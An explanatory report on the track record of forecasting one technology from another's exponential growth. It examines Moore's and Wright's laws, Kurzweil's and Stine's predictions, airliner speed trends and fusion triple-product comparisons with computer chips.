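# Forecasting one technology from another's exponential growth: the track record

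## What does it mean to forecast one technology from another's growth curve?

Forecasting one technology from another's growth curve means using the measured rate of improvement of one technology, most often computing, to predict how fast a different technology will improve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made such a forecast in *Expect exponential progress*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in April 2008. He wrote that a dollar bought a billion times more computation than it had in 1965, and that the next 25 years would bring another billionfold gain. He considered nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across, to be an information technology too, so he expected its capability to double "about every year". He also expected the growth in computing speed to "unlock a solution to global warming".

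Kurzweil could point to four decades of prices and speeds for computers, but he gave no measurements for nanotechnology in the column. He took the yearly doubling from computing. In this forecast, computing is the source, the technology whose curve the forecaster borrows, and nanotechnology is the target, the technology being forecast.

### Growth rates, and why the borrowed one matters

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage each year. Its growth plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. The total growth factor over a period is 2 raised to the power of the period divided by the doubling time.

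| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | about 1,000-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold | about 10,000-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 5 years | 15% | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 10 years | 7% | 2-fold | 4-fold |

Suppose a forecaster borrows a two-year doubling time for a technology that really doubles every ten years. The forecast is 32-fold growth in ten years and about 1,000-fold in twenty, but the technology grows only 2-fold and 4-fold. The forecast is 16 times too high after ten years and 256 times too high after twenty, even though the forecaster was right that the technology would grow exponentially.

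The curve people borrow most is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, originally described a faster rate. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the number of components per circuit that minimized the cost of each component had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The End of Moore's Law* that Moore's graph had only four real data points: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for 1962 to 1965.

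Ten years later Moore found that the yearly doubling had roughly held, and he split the growth into its sources. By the doubling rule, the number of components on the most complex chips should have grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, credited a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines. That left a factor of about 100 for what he called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the surface. He saw room for only one more factor of four from cleverness, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

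Later writers also used the name for transistor speed, memory per chip and disk capacity, among other things. A version in which computing speed doubles every 18 months is also common. The first three rows of the table have all been called "Moore's law", but over twenty years they differ by a factor of a thousand, so anyone who borrows the law has to choose a version first.

No exponential goes on forever. The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971), a report for the US Department of Defense, gives the example of research and development spending, which would have overtaken the entire gross national product long before 2000 if it had kept growing as it did in the mid-1960s. Technologies more often follow an S-curve, growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens as it nears a limit. Early on, an S-curve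 is very hard to tell from an exponential. The standard S-curve, the logistic, falls below a pure exponential by the share of the limit already reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of the limit and 10% below at 10%. Real measurements scatter by more than that, so a forecaster usually has to get the limit from physics or economics, not from the data.

Moore's law ties improvement to the calendar. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had tied it to production in 1936, using the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, and that percentage is the learning rate. In the notation of the *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies the rule to magnets and lasers for fusion plants:

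Y = aXᵇ

Here Y is the cost of a unit, X the number of units produced so far, a the cost of the first unit, and b a negative number. The learning rate is 1 − 2ᵇ, so a learning rate of 20% corresponds to b of about −0.32.

Solar panels are the usual example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, their price fell by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity for more than four decades, from $106 per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, as capacity doubled almost 21 times. Those two prices imply a fall closer to 24% per doubling. At exactly 20%, the 2019 price would have been about a dollar per watt. Small errors in a learning rate compound, just as errors in a doubling time do.

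Wright's law and Moore's law often give the same forecast. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared them on 62 technologies and found that cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. When it does, a cost that falls with production also falls steadily with time, so the data don't distinguish the two laws. If production stalls, Wright's law predicts that the cost will stop falling, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling. This difference matters a good deal when forecasting a technology that hardly anyone manufactures yet.

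### Five ways of borrowing a curve

Forecasters borrow in five distinct ways, and a single article can contain several of them.

- A *same-rate analogy* is a forecast that the target will improve as fast as the source. Kurzweil's yearly doubling for nanotechnology is one, and so is any promise of "a Moore's law for batteries".
- A *lead-lag forecast* assumes that the target will repeat the source's curve after a fixed delay. Forecasters in the 1970s, for example, read the future speed of airliners off the speeds that combat aircraft had already reached.
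- An *envelope curve* is one curve over the peaks of successive devices, which the forecaster extends on the assumption that some new device will continue it. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, ran one through electromechanical, relay, vacuum-tube, transistor and integrated-circuit computers, and expected another kind of machine to take over when chips could shrink no further.
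- An *input-to-outcome inference* treats the growth of an input as growth in the result people want. Kurzweil's step from faster computers to a solution for global warming is an example.
- A *borrowed learning rate* is a cost forecast for a young technology that uses the learning rate of a mature one. An analyst does this by assuming that hydrogen electrolysers, the machines that split water with electricity, will get 20% cheaper per doubling because solar panels did.

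François Hetman described several of these methods in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey for NATO's aerospace advisory group. They included analogy, envelope curves and "trend correlation", or forecasting by "precursive" indicators, which is an older name for the lead-lag forecast. Many of his examples used aircraft speed. His "analogy" was mostly a comparison with biological growth, and he thought some of the biological versions far-fetched.

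Hetman also described weaknesses in the other methods. A lead-lag forecast needs a known lag, but the devices of the leading and following technologies rarely reach the same level of performance, so the forecaster has to interpolate to find it. An envelope curve avoids the saturation of any single device, but Hetman expected the envelope itself to become an S-curve over the long term. He also noted that writers on the method had been reusing the same examples for a decade, and he doubted that it had made much progress.

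Forecasters often borrow a learning rate from another technology because they have no other rate to use. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) note in *The structure of technological learning* that a young technology's learning rate is either impossible to measure or very uncertain. Their projections for electrolyser stacks therefore assume a rate of 20% per doubling, with 15% and 25% as alternatives. A forecaster who has to assume a rate can at least show how much the forecast changes with it.

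An input-to-outcome inference carries a risk that the other four do not. The input can grow exactly as forecast and the outcome can still fail to occur, because something other than the input was limiting it.

### Extending a technology's own curve is a different forecast

In 1965, Moore forecast chips by extending their own growth curve. Kurzweil's 2008 column also includes a forecast of this type, based on solar's own growth rate. He wrote that the power generated from solar was doubling every two years, so in 20 years (ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold) it could meet all the world's energy needs.

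The distinction matters because researchers have systematically tested forecasts of a technology from its own past trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made forecasts for 53 technologies from past dates, using only the cost data available at each date, and compared them with what happened. Their method starts from the latest cost and assumes that its logarithm will keep changing at its average past rate, with random shocks that accumulate over time. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, and one formula described this growth fairly well across all the technologies, so a forecaster can attach realistic error bars.

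Those error bars do not apply to a forecast borrowed from another technology's curve, because they cover only the chance that a technology departs from its own past trend. Farmer and Lafond's comparison of three energy technologies shows how widely such trends can differ. Over 150 years the price of coal, after inflation, fluctuated by a factor of about three with no long-term direction. Electricity from nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear power and solar panels entered practical use within two years of each other, and a forecaster who had applied either one's rate to the other would have got even the direction wrong.

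### The law of accelerating returns

Forecasting one technology from another's growth curve would be safe if fast exponential improvement were a feature of technology in general, not just of particular technologies. Kurzweil's 2001 essay roughly argues this, calling it the law of accelerating returns, and many such forecasts rely on the idea.

Kurzweil argues that technology is an evolutionary process in which people use the better methods from one stage to build the next, so the rate of progress itself rises. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money, which speeds up progress further. Each method eventually exhausts its potential, but a new one replaces it and the exponential growth continues. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

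His main quantitative evidence is a plot of speed per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time shrank from three years before 1950 to two years by the mid-1960s and one year by 2001. In 2008 he forecast a billionfold gain in 25 years. That requires 30 doublings, or one every ten months, so the forecast assumes that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

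All 49 machines are computers, though, so they make a fair case for an envelope curve in computing but give no information about the rate of improvement anywhere else. The study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues supports half of the thesis. It found that exponential improvement is common, even in beer production, but that most technologies improve more slowly than information technology. Nagy and colleagues were answering Bill Gates, who had complained that people were "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model" because exponential improvement is rare. Our World in Data is closer to Gates and lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as products that do not get exponentially cheaper as people make more of them. Part of the disagreement is probably due to the choice of technologies, because Nagy and colleagues could only use those with at least ten unbroken years of published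 cost and production figures.

Neither view helps a forecaster who wants to apply one technology's growth rate to another. The writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks Moore's law reflects something deep in the nature of technology, ran into the same difficulty in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* Looking at curves for chips, bandwidth and storage that differed only in slope, he asked, "Why is the doubling period in one technology eight years versus two?" A general law of exponential progress would have to explain that difference before anyone could use it to date a forecast.

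### Three tests for a borrowed forecast

Judging old forecasts loosely is easy, because almost any technology improves somewhat and almost any prophecy comes partly true. Three questions, the same for every case, make it harder:

1. Did the measured quantity grow at the forecast rate, within about a quarter?
2. Did the promised level or event arrive on time, within about a quarter of the forecast's length?
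3. Did the promised consequence follow?

Under the first test, a forecast of 40% growth a year passes if the real figure was between about 30% and 50%. This margin is generous because 40% growth compounds to 29-fold over ten years and 30% to only 14-fold, so a forecast can pass while predicting about twice the level actually reached. Under the second test, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 passes if the event came no more than about five years late. These thresholds are this report's own, not a standard from the forecasting literature, and different ones would change the result in some borderline cases.

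Some forecasts are too vague for the first test. Kurzweil's column named no unit for the "capability" of nanotechnology, so nobody can check whether it doubled every year. The third test needs the most judgement, because a consequence can follow for reasons unrelated to the curve. It also matters most to whoever paid for the technology, because they want the result, such as an aircraft for the Air Force or a cure for a patient.

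## Did aircraft speed keep following its curve?

Aircraft speed grew roughly exponentially for the first half of the twentieth century, and then airline travel stopped getting faster. While the growth lasted, forecasters extended the trend from aircraft to rockets, from rockets to machines that had not yet been invented, and from fighters to airliners. One of these forecasts seems to have come true almost to the month, and people who believe in technology curves still cite it.

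### The 1953 speed curve

According to the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine's 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speed of vehicles against time in 1953 to convince people that space flight was close and that the Air Force should act. From the curve, they predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity, the speed needed to circle the Earth without falling back, late in 1957. Escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth, would follow shortly afterwards.

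The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The Soviet news agency's announcement, reprinted in Air Force Magazine (2007), gave the satellite's speed as about 8,000 metres per second, or 28,800 km/h. The Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959, and both dates fit the curve.

If the office wrote these dates down in 1953, this is one of the best technology forecasts anyone has made, but there is little evidence that it did. Kevin Kelly's retelling in *The Technium* quotes Damien Broderick's *The Spike*, which discusses Stine's essay at length, so both probably go back to Stine. None of these accounts cites a document from 1953. Stine may well have heard the story first hand, because he worked closely with William O. Davis, a former chief of the office. But he published it more than three years after Sputnik, when a correct forecast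 was more likely to be retold than a wrong one.

The 1957 date is also hard to get from aircraft speeds alone. Kelly gives the speed of the Wright brothers' first flight as 6.8 km/h in 1903, their speed two years later as 60 km/h, and the record in 1953 as 1,215 km/h. Orbital speed was about 24 times that record. An exponential drawn from the 1903 flight to the 1953 record doubles every 6.7 years and reaches orbital speed in about 1984. Starting from the 1905 flight instead gives a doubling every 11 years and orbital speed in about 2003, close to the "Year 2000" that Kelly says the optimists expected for a Moon landing. To arrive at 1957, the officers must have included rockets, bent the line upwards, or both. The German V-2 missile had flown at more than 5,000 km/h during the Second World War, so a chart that included missiles needed only another factor of five to reach orbital speed.

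Kelly also writes that the Air Force had no indication except the curve that it could be done. This is too strong, because in March 1948 a panel of civilian scientists advising the Defense Department judged the technical feasibility of an Earth satellite to be clearly established. The panel recommended waiting because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use that justified the cost. So by 1953 the main open question was when a government would pay for a satellite.

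### How an exponential became infinite speed

Stine described how to build such a curve, starting with a person walking at 4 mph and running at 10 mph in 30,000 BC, then adding a horse at 30 mph in 2000 BC and ships at up to 40 mph by 1800. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. The aeroplane began at 30 mph in 1903 and reached 200 mph in the 1920s, 500 mph in the late 1930s, Mach 1 in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952. Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 660 mph at the height where airliners fly. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a new kind took over at a higher speed, so the envelope curve over all of them kept getting steeper.

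He then looked for a scale that would turn the envelope into a straight line. On ordinary graph paper the curve was nearly flat until recently and then shot upwards. On a logarithmic speed scale, where an exponential is straight, it still bent upwards. Stine then put time on a reversed logarithmic scale as well, and the curve still bent upwards. He concluded that speed was growing faster than exponentially, and that the curve would become vertical by 1982. Vehicles with people on board would then reach "near-infinite speeds". He worried that this date might be too conservative.

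A curve can become infinite at a finite date if its doubling time keeps shrinking, whereas an exponential never does because its doubling time is fixed. If one doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, infinitely many doublings take only 20 years. Stine's points do have shrinking doubling times. Speed doubled about twice in the 3,900 years between the horse and the fastest train of 1905, then about two and a half times in the 42 years between that train and Mach 1. The reversed time scale is also a problem because it measures the time left before an end date that the forecaster has to choose before plotting anything.

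Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds. He treated the curve as evidence that a major breakthrough had to be on the way, probably within a few years. He thought that all such trend curves were rising in the same manner and would become vertical before 2000, and he made several other forecasts on this basis. (A later section takes up the one about computer circuits.)

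| Quantity | Stine's forecast in 1961 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of vehicles with people on board | Near-infinite by 1982 | The Apollo 10 crew reached about 39,900 km/h in 1969, and nobody has gone much faster since |
| Energy under one person's control | As much as the whole sun generates, by 1981 | The sun's output is still roughly 20 trillion times the energy use of all humanity |
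| Life expectancy | Anyone born after 2000 lives forever, barring accidents | People born since 2000 still die of disease |
| Population | No room on Earth for everybody early in the twenty-first century | About 8 billion people live on Earth, and growth has slowed |
| Fusion power | Commercial "within a matter of years" | No commercial fusion plant exists |

A plain exponential would have failed too, though by less. Observational Epidemiology's *Back when 50 miles was a long way* (2013) quotes the anthropologist David Graeber as saying that the top speed of human travel was about 100 mph in 1900 and seemed to rise exponentially for the next seventy years. Rising from 100 mph to Apollo 10's speed in that time meant doubling every 8.7 years. If that rate had continued, the fastest travellers would now be moving at more than two million miles an hour.

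In *STINE*, a mailing-list post with an extract from *The Spike*, Broderick (1997) called Stine's trends "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". Trains and rockets arose from different causes, and neither gave any reason to expect a third machine. Broderick also pointed out that Stine needed two impossible forecasts to support each other. Nothing can exceed the speed of light, and Broderick calculated that even getting a 100-ton ship to 99.99% of it would take the energy of more than 220 million megatons of explosive. The relativistic formula gives closer to 150 million, which is still out of reach unless each traveller commands the energy of a star, as Stine forecast.

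Broderick had already asked Stine about the forecasts. He reported in *Re: PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation* (1996) that Stine stood by them and said science fiction was *still* too conservative. Yet Stine's 1986 sequel had left out the most extreme trends. It forecast that people a hundred years later would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature.

Stine's most serious argument was that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. Scientists in 1930, he wrote, expected no controlled nuclear reaction before 2000, and physicists achieved one about a decade later. Science-fiction writers had predicted space flight around 1975. He was right about these cases, but informed forecasts were improving without relying on a curve that became vertical. Judith Merril's introduction to the essay cites a timetable that *Look* magazine compiled from well-informed sources in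 January 1960. It predicted men in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Stine himself had earlier guessed 1967 for the first man in orbit. People who knew which rockets were under construction could forecast the next decade well without expecting speeds to become infinite.

Forecasters later used this kind of curve as an example of what to avoid. In *Net Technical Assessment* (1974), a study of forecasting methods for the Pentagon's research agency, Hawxhurst printed the same data in two forms. He labelled the near-vertical version an invalid forecast and advised forecasters to measure progress relative to the theoretical limit, such as the speed of light.

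### Reading airliner speeds off fighters

Some forecasters made a more modest prediction, using the speed of one existing kind of aircraft to predict the speed of another. Writers on the subject usually trace this lead-lag forecast to Ralph Lenz, an Air Force planner who had written the MIT master's thesis *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959). The physicist Robert Ayres published a well-known version, which Hawxhurst reprinted as the "aircraft speed precursor forecast".

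The chart plots speed on a logarithmic scale from 1920 to 2000, with fighters and bombers along an upper line and transport aircraft along a lower one. To forecast transport speeds, the forecaster finds when combat aircraft reached a given speed and adds the delay between the two lines. The forecast therefore extends only as far ahead as the delay, unless the forecaster also extends the combat line. The chart has a point marked Mach 2.7, or about 2,900 km/h, and Hetman's version also has one at Mach 2.2.

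These numbers were probably not independent predictions. Mach 2.2 was the original design speed of Concorde, the airliner that Britain and France were building together, and Mach 2.7 was the design speed of Boeing's American rival. These speeds show that the planned aircraft fit the trend, but not whether airlines would buy them.

Airliners could reasonably be expected to trail combat aircraft, because military budgets paid for most of the technology. The prototype of the Boeing 707, the first successful American jet airliner, flew in 1954 with jet engines, swept-back wings and titanium parts. American military aircraft had first used these in 1942, 1947 and 1952 respectively, so the delays were twelve, seven and two years. Hetman complained that the lag is hard to pin down, and here it varied from one technology to another within a single aeroplane.

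Lags in speed were somewhat more regular. The first jet fighters entered service in 1944 with a top speed of about 870 km/h, and airliners reached a similar cruising speed 14 years later with the 707. The first Mach 2 fighter, the F-104, entered service in 1958. A forecaster who added the same 14 years would have expected a Mach 2 airliner in 1972. Concorde, which cruised at just over Mach 2 (about 2,180 km/h), began carrying passengers in January 1976. The forecast would have been about four years early, much closer than any of Stine's.

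The US Congress ended funding for the Mach 2.7 airliner in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, and the plane never entered service. The combat line also stopped rising. Ayres's version has a Mach 6 mark on the way to 2000, but the F-15 fighter of the 1970s, with a top speed of about Mach 2.5, is faster than the F-35 that the United States buys now. A forecaster who extended the combat line to see beyond the 14-year horizon was using a curve that had already begun to flatten.

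An S-curve did not solve the problem either. Hetman reproduced a chart that fitted American combat speeds with a curve modelled on biological growth, flattening towards a limit of 17,400 mph, the speed of an orbiting satellite. Orbital speed is a real physical limit for something flying round the Earth, but the fastest jet that any air force has kept in service, the American SR-71 spy plane, reached only about an eighth of it. The National Materials Advisory Board recorded that early forecasters had made the opposite mistake by taking the speed of sound as the upper limit for aircraft, which aircraft soon passed.

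Hetman's envelope chart for vehicle speeds in general was bolder. It continued above missiles and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets, interplanetary craft and interstellar spacecraft, and its time axis ended in 2000.

### Airlines were buying something else

Many people in aviation expected supersonic travel to become normal. In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, a Boeing conference paper, Goodmanson and Romberg (1962) thought that supersonic aircraft would likely carry most future long-haul traffic.

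Nine years later, the National Materials Advisory Board used airliners as an example of how a trend can mislead a forecaster who picks the wrong measure, or "pacing parameter". The trend in speed implied that the new wide-bodied "air buses" would all be Mach 2 aircraft. They flew below the speed of sound because their buyers cared mainly about the cost of moving a ton of load one mile. The board noted that the aircraft did fit the trend in ton-miles per hour, which is load multiplied by speed.

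This measure worked better because it counts seats as well as speed. Concorde, with 100 seats at 2,180 km/h, provided about 218,000 seat-kilometres an hour, while an early Boeing 747, with about 370 seats at 900 km/h, provided about 333,000. The slower 747 was therefore about 50% more productive by the measure airlines cared about, and it burned far less fuel per seat. *Technological change and productivity growth in the air transport industry*, a study of American civil aviation, also multiplies speed by passenger capacity, and describes progress as coming in waves that kept the best of the older technology. Ingenia's *What Price Speed* credits the jet engine and much larger aeroplanes with the growth of air travel and its lower fares. Aviation kept improving quickly after 1958, but mostly in size and cost.

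The wrong measure can also make progress look faster than it is. Hawxhurst's example was a chart of the energy released by a single weapon, which rose almost vertically from gunpowder shells to the Hiroshima bomb and then to a Soviet test of about 60 megatons in the early 1960s. He called this a poor measure because a very large bomb concentrates too much energy in one place. He suggested instead measuring the area that a given weight of bomb could cover with a given intensity of energy. The energy chart had by then reached a level labelled the effective limit of utility, and military planners had no need for a more powerful weapon.

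In principle, a forecaster can check for this error in advance by asking who pays for each improvement and whether they would pay for more of it. Air forces paid for speed as long as it helped their aircraft survive and win. Airlines paid for it as long as faster aircraft also lowered the cost of a seat, as the early jets did. Above the speed of sound, flying faster no longer lowered that cost, so whether speed or cost kept improving depended on which one buyers chose.

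In *A New Phase in Aviation?* (1968), Robert Cockburn of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment wrote that the speeds of military and civil aircraft had doubled every decade for over 50 years. He did not extend the trend, because the factors behind it had changed, and he argued that forecasters needed a new basis for prediction. Economic considerations increasingly dominated innovation, and he expected subsonic aircraft to remain the mainstay of civil and military aviation for many years.

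Cockburn was still too optimistic about supersonic travel, though he had some physical grounds for it. He found that transport efficiency stayed roughly constant above high subsonic speeds and was best around Mach 0.8 and Mach 3, so he expected supersonic aircraft to meet a growing civil demand on the longer international routes. But the sonic boom kept supersonic airliners off most land routes, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Oil prices also rose sharply that year. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, with the British and French national carriers.

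### Fifty-eight years of growth, then none

In *Moore's Curse*, an IEEE Spectrum essay against treating Moore's law as a guide to technology in general, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil compares the speeds of intercontinental passenger travel. Large ocean liners travelled at about 35 km/h in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h in 1958. That is growth of 5.6% a year, or a doubling roughly every 13 years. Passenger speed has stayed essentially constant since. If the growth had continued, airliners in 2026 would fly at about 36,000 km/h, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit and would take them from London to New York in about nine minutes.

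Sources disagree slightly about how airliner cruising speeds have changed since the Boeing 707. Smil puts the Boeing 787's cruising speed a few percent above the 707's. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives 525 knots (972 km/h) for the 707 and between about 480 and 510 knots (889 to 945 km/h) for airliners today, which would mean airliners have slowed down. The difference probably comes from which of the 707's cruising speeds each source uses. In the MIT piece, the aeronautics professor Mark Drela says fuel economy is the main reason airliners haven't gotten faster. Going faster burns more fuel per passenger-mile, especially with the large-fan engines of newer airliners.

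Smil's growth rate also averages over very uneven progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, which traces the fastest crossings over several centuries, found at least seven jumps, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Two were equal to more than a hundred years, including the first non-stop flight. Speed rose when travellers moved from liners to propeller aircraft to jets. Averaging over these jumps gives a growth rate, but no reason to expect the next kind of vehicle to arrive on schedule.

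Another vehicle did arrive, nearly on schedule. From the 707 in 1958 to Concorde in 1976, the speed of the fastest Western airliner in service grew by 5.1% a year, close to Smil's 5.6%. But the curve ended in 1958 for the aircraft that nearly everyone flew on. The British and French governments paid for Concorde, and airlines never took over the cost. An envelope curve records only the best device of its time, so a forecaster who relied on one in 1976 would have missed that ordinary air travel had stopped getting faster nearly two decades earlier.

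Governments continued to consider a successor. In 1978 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether a second generation of supersonic airliners would justify more federal research money, and the office published its report, *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, in 1980. No second generation entered service, and Concorde retired in 2003.

No supersonic airliner is in service in 2026. The American company Boom flew a small demonstrator, the XB-1, past the speed of sound in January 2025, but its planned airliner, Overture, has yet to fly. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the US aviation regulator to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft shaped to soften the sonic boom to a thump, first flew that October. Boom designed Overture to cruise at Mach 1.7, so even if it enters service it will be slower than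 Concorde was in 1976.

### The three tests

The table applies the three tests to the main forecasts. The Mach 2 row uses the 14-year lag worked out above.

| Forecast | Did speed grow at the forecast rate? | Did the level arrive on time? | Did the consequence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force curve: orbital speed late in 1957 | Cannot be judged, because the accounts give no rate | Yes, if the office set the date in 1953 | Partly: space flight came, but the Soviet Union got there first |
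| Stine: near-infinite speed by 1982 | No | No | No |
| Lead-lag: Mach 2 airliners in about 1972 | Yes until 1976, no afterwards | Borderline: about four years late, against a margin of three and a half | No: long-haul traffic stayed subsonic |
| Lead-lag: Mach 2.7 airliners | No | No | No |

Stine's forecasts for energy and lifespan also fail all three tests. Although the Air Force curve has the best result in the table, it is the most poorly documented, so it should count for little until someone finds the original chart. The Mach 2 airliner is a more useful case. The lead-lag method predicted the date of the aircraft to within a few years but was wrong about how people would travel.

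## Did fusion research keep pace with Moore's law?

Fusion research kept pace with Moore's law from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, when the performance record for its most successful type of machine stopped rising. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, releases the energy that makes the sun shine, and physicists have been trying to generate electricity from it since the 1950s. Unlike airlines, which had no use for faster airliners, fusion researchers badly wanted more performance. They needed a much larger machine to get it, and governments took decades to pay for one.

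### What the triple product measures

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose electrons and nuclei. Most experiments have used a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls.

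A plasma constantly loses heat, and in a power plant the fusion reactions have to replace most or all of it. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions for this, which depend on the density of the nuclei (n), their temperature (T) and the energy confinement time (τ), roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. Researchers multiply the three to get the triple product, nTτ.

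According to Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy*, a power plant needs a triple product (density × temperature × confinement time) of about 5 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. One keV is about 11.6 million degrees. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV would reach this with a confinement time of 3.3 seconds.

The triple product can be a misleading measure of progress. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that higher density can make up for shorter confinement time, and vice versa, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature. The American experiment MagLIF, for example, exceeded 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV, which is too cold for the fuel to produce much energy.

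### The chart that put fusion beside computer chips

It is unclear who first compared the triple product with Moore's law, but the comparison was in print by January 2004. Gia Tuong Hoang and Jean Jacquinot, who worked on the French tokamak Tore Supra, wrote in *Controlled fusion* (Physics World, 2004) that fusion performance had doubled every 1.8 years, compared with every two years for the number of transistors on a chip and every three for the energy of particle accelerators.

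The best-known version of the chart appears in *What will we learn from ITER?* by Lister and Weisen (2005), two physicists in Lausanne. The labels are easiest to read in the slides of Lister's talk *ITER rendez-vous with a planetary challenge* (2007). The fusion line starts with the Soviet tokamak T-3 in the late 1960s, passes through a series of American and French machines, and ends with three large machines of the 1980s and 1990s: TFTR at Princeton, JET in Britain and JT-60U in Japan. The chip line runs from Intel's 4004 to the Pentium 4. The chart also shows a target of about 6 × 10²¹, above the last fusion points, for ITER, a much larger tokamak that an international consortium is building in France. Other fusion researchers adopted the comparison, and Janeschitz (2009) showed a similar one at an engineering conference.

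The three lines share an axis labelled "performance", so their slopes can be compared but their heights cannot. Lister and Weisen also acknowledged using a "somewhat arbitrary timescale". They dated accelerators by when physicists planned them and tokamaks by when the experiments took place.

The 1.8-year figure is about right for the period it covers. In the data that Wurzel and Hsu compiled, the triple product rose about 40,000-fold, from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in T-3 in 1969 to 7.9 × 10²⁰ in TFTR in 1995, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, fitted an exponential to Lister and Weisen's points and also got 1.7 years, compared with 1.9 years for transistors.

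Other estimates of the same progress differ by a factor of a thousand. *The Lawson criterion*, from the French atomic energy agency (CEA), gives a thousandfold gain since the late 1960s, Physics World gives almost 10,000-fold, and Lister and Weisen give a millionfold. Spread over 30 years, these gains mean a doubling every 3.0, 2.3 and 1.5 years, and only the last is faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. An interview in ITER's *On the road to Geneva ... once more* puts progress at tenfold per decade and calls this comparable to the growth of computer memory, although Moore's law gives 32-fold per decade.

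Growth also slowed over the period the average covers. By 1984 an American tokamak, Alcator C, had reached a triple product of 1.2 × 10²⁰, which meant a doubling every 1.2 years since T-3. From then until TFTR's record in 1995, the triple product doubled only every four years. The slowdown began well before anyone published the comparison with chips.

None of these physicists used the trend line to predict when a fusion power plant would be built. They had measured fusion's own rate of improvement, so they didn't need to use the one for chips. The comparison added the suggestion that fusion, like computing, could be relied on to keep improving. Hoang and Jacquinot expected ITER to start in 2015 and Lister said 2016, dates that probably came from the construction schedule. Extending the line from TFTR's record at 1.8 years per doubling reaches ITER's target in about 2000, so fusion was already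 behind its own trend when the article appeared in 2004.

The Economist's *Bouillabaisse sushi* (2004) attacked the comparison within weeks. It calculated that doubling every 1.8 years for the four decades to commercial fusion would mean a four-million-fold improvement, and took this as a sign of how primitive fusion still was. This was wrong, because the triple product needed to rise only about sixfold from TFTR's level. Most of the four decades were for other problems, such as running continuously and finding materials that could survive in a reactor. The magazine's better objection was that even the most primitive chips were useful enough to sell, whereas a fusion machine earns nothing until it is powerful and reliable enough to run a power plant.

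### What happened after the 1990s

TFTR set the tokamak triple-product record in February 1995, at a temperature of 43 keV, or about 500 million degrees. That was hotter than a power plant would need, and the fusion power was only 16% of the heating power. JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power in 1997, about 63% of its heating power. No tokamak has had a higher gain, or ratio of fusion power to heating power, but JET did not set a triple-product record.

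Some sources, including ITER, instead give the record to the Japanese machine JT-60U. Jacquinot's *Fifty years in fusion and the way forward* (2009) credits it with 1.25 × 10²¹. Wurzel and Hsu's best figure for it is lower, 5.6 × 10²⁰, probably because they converted the confinement times from different laboratories to a common definition. Either way, the record dates from the 1990s.

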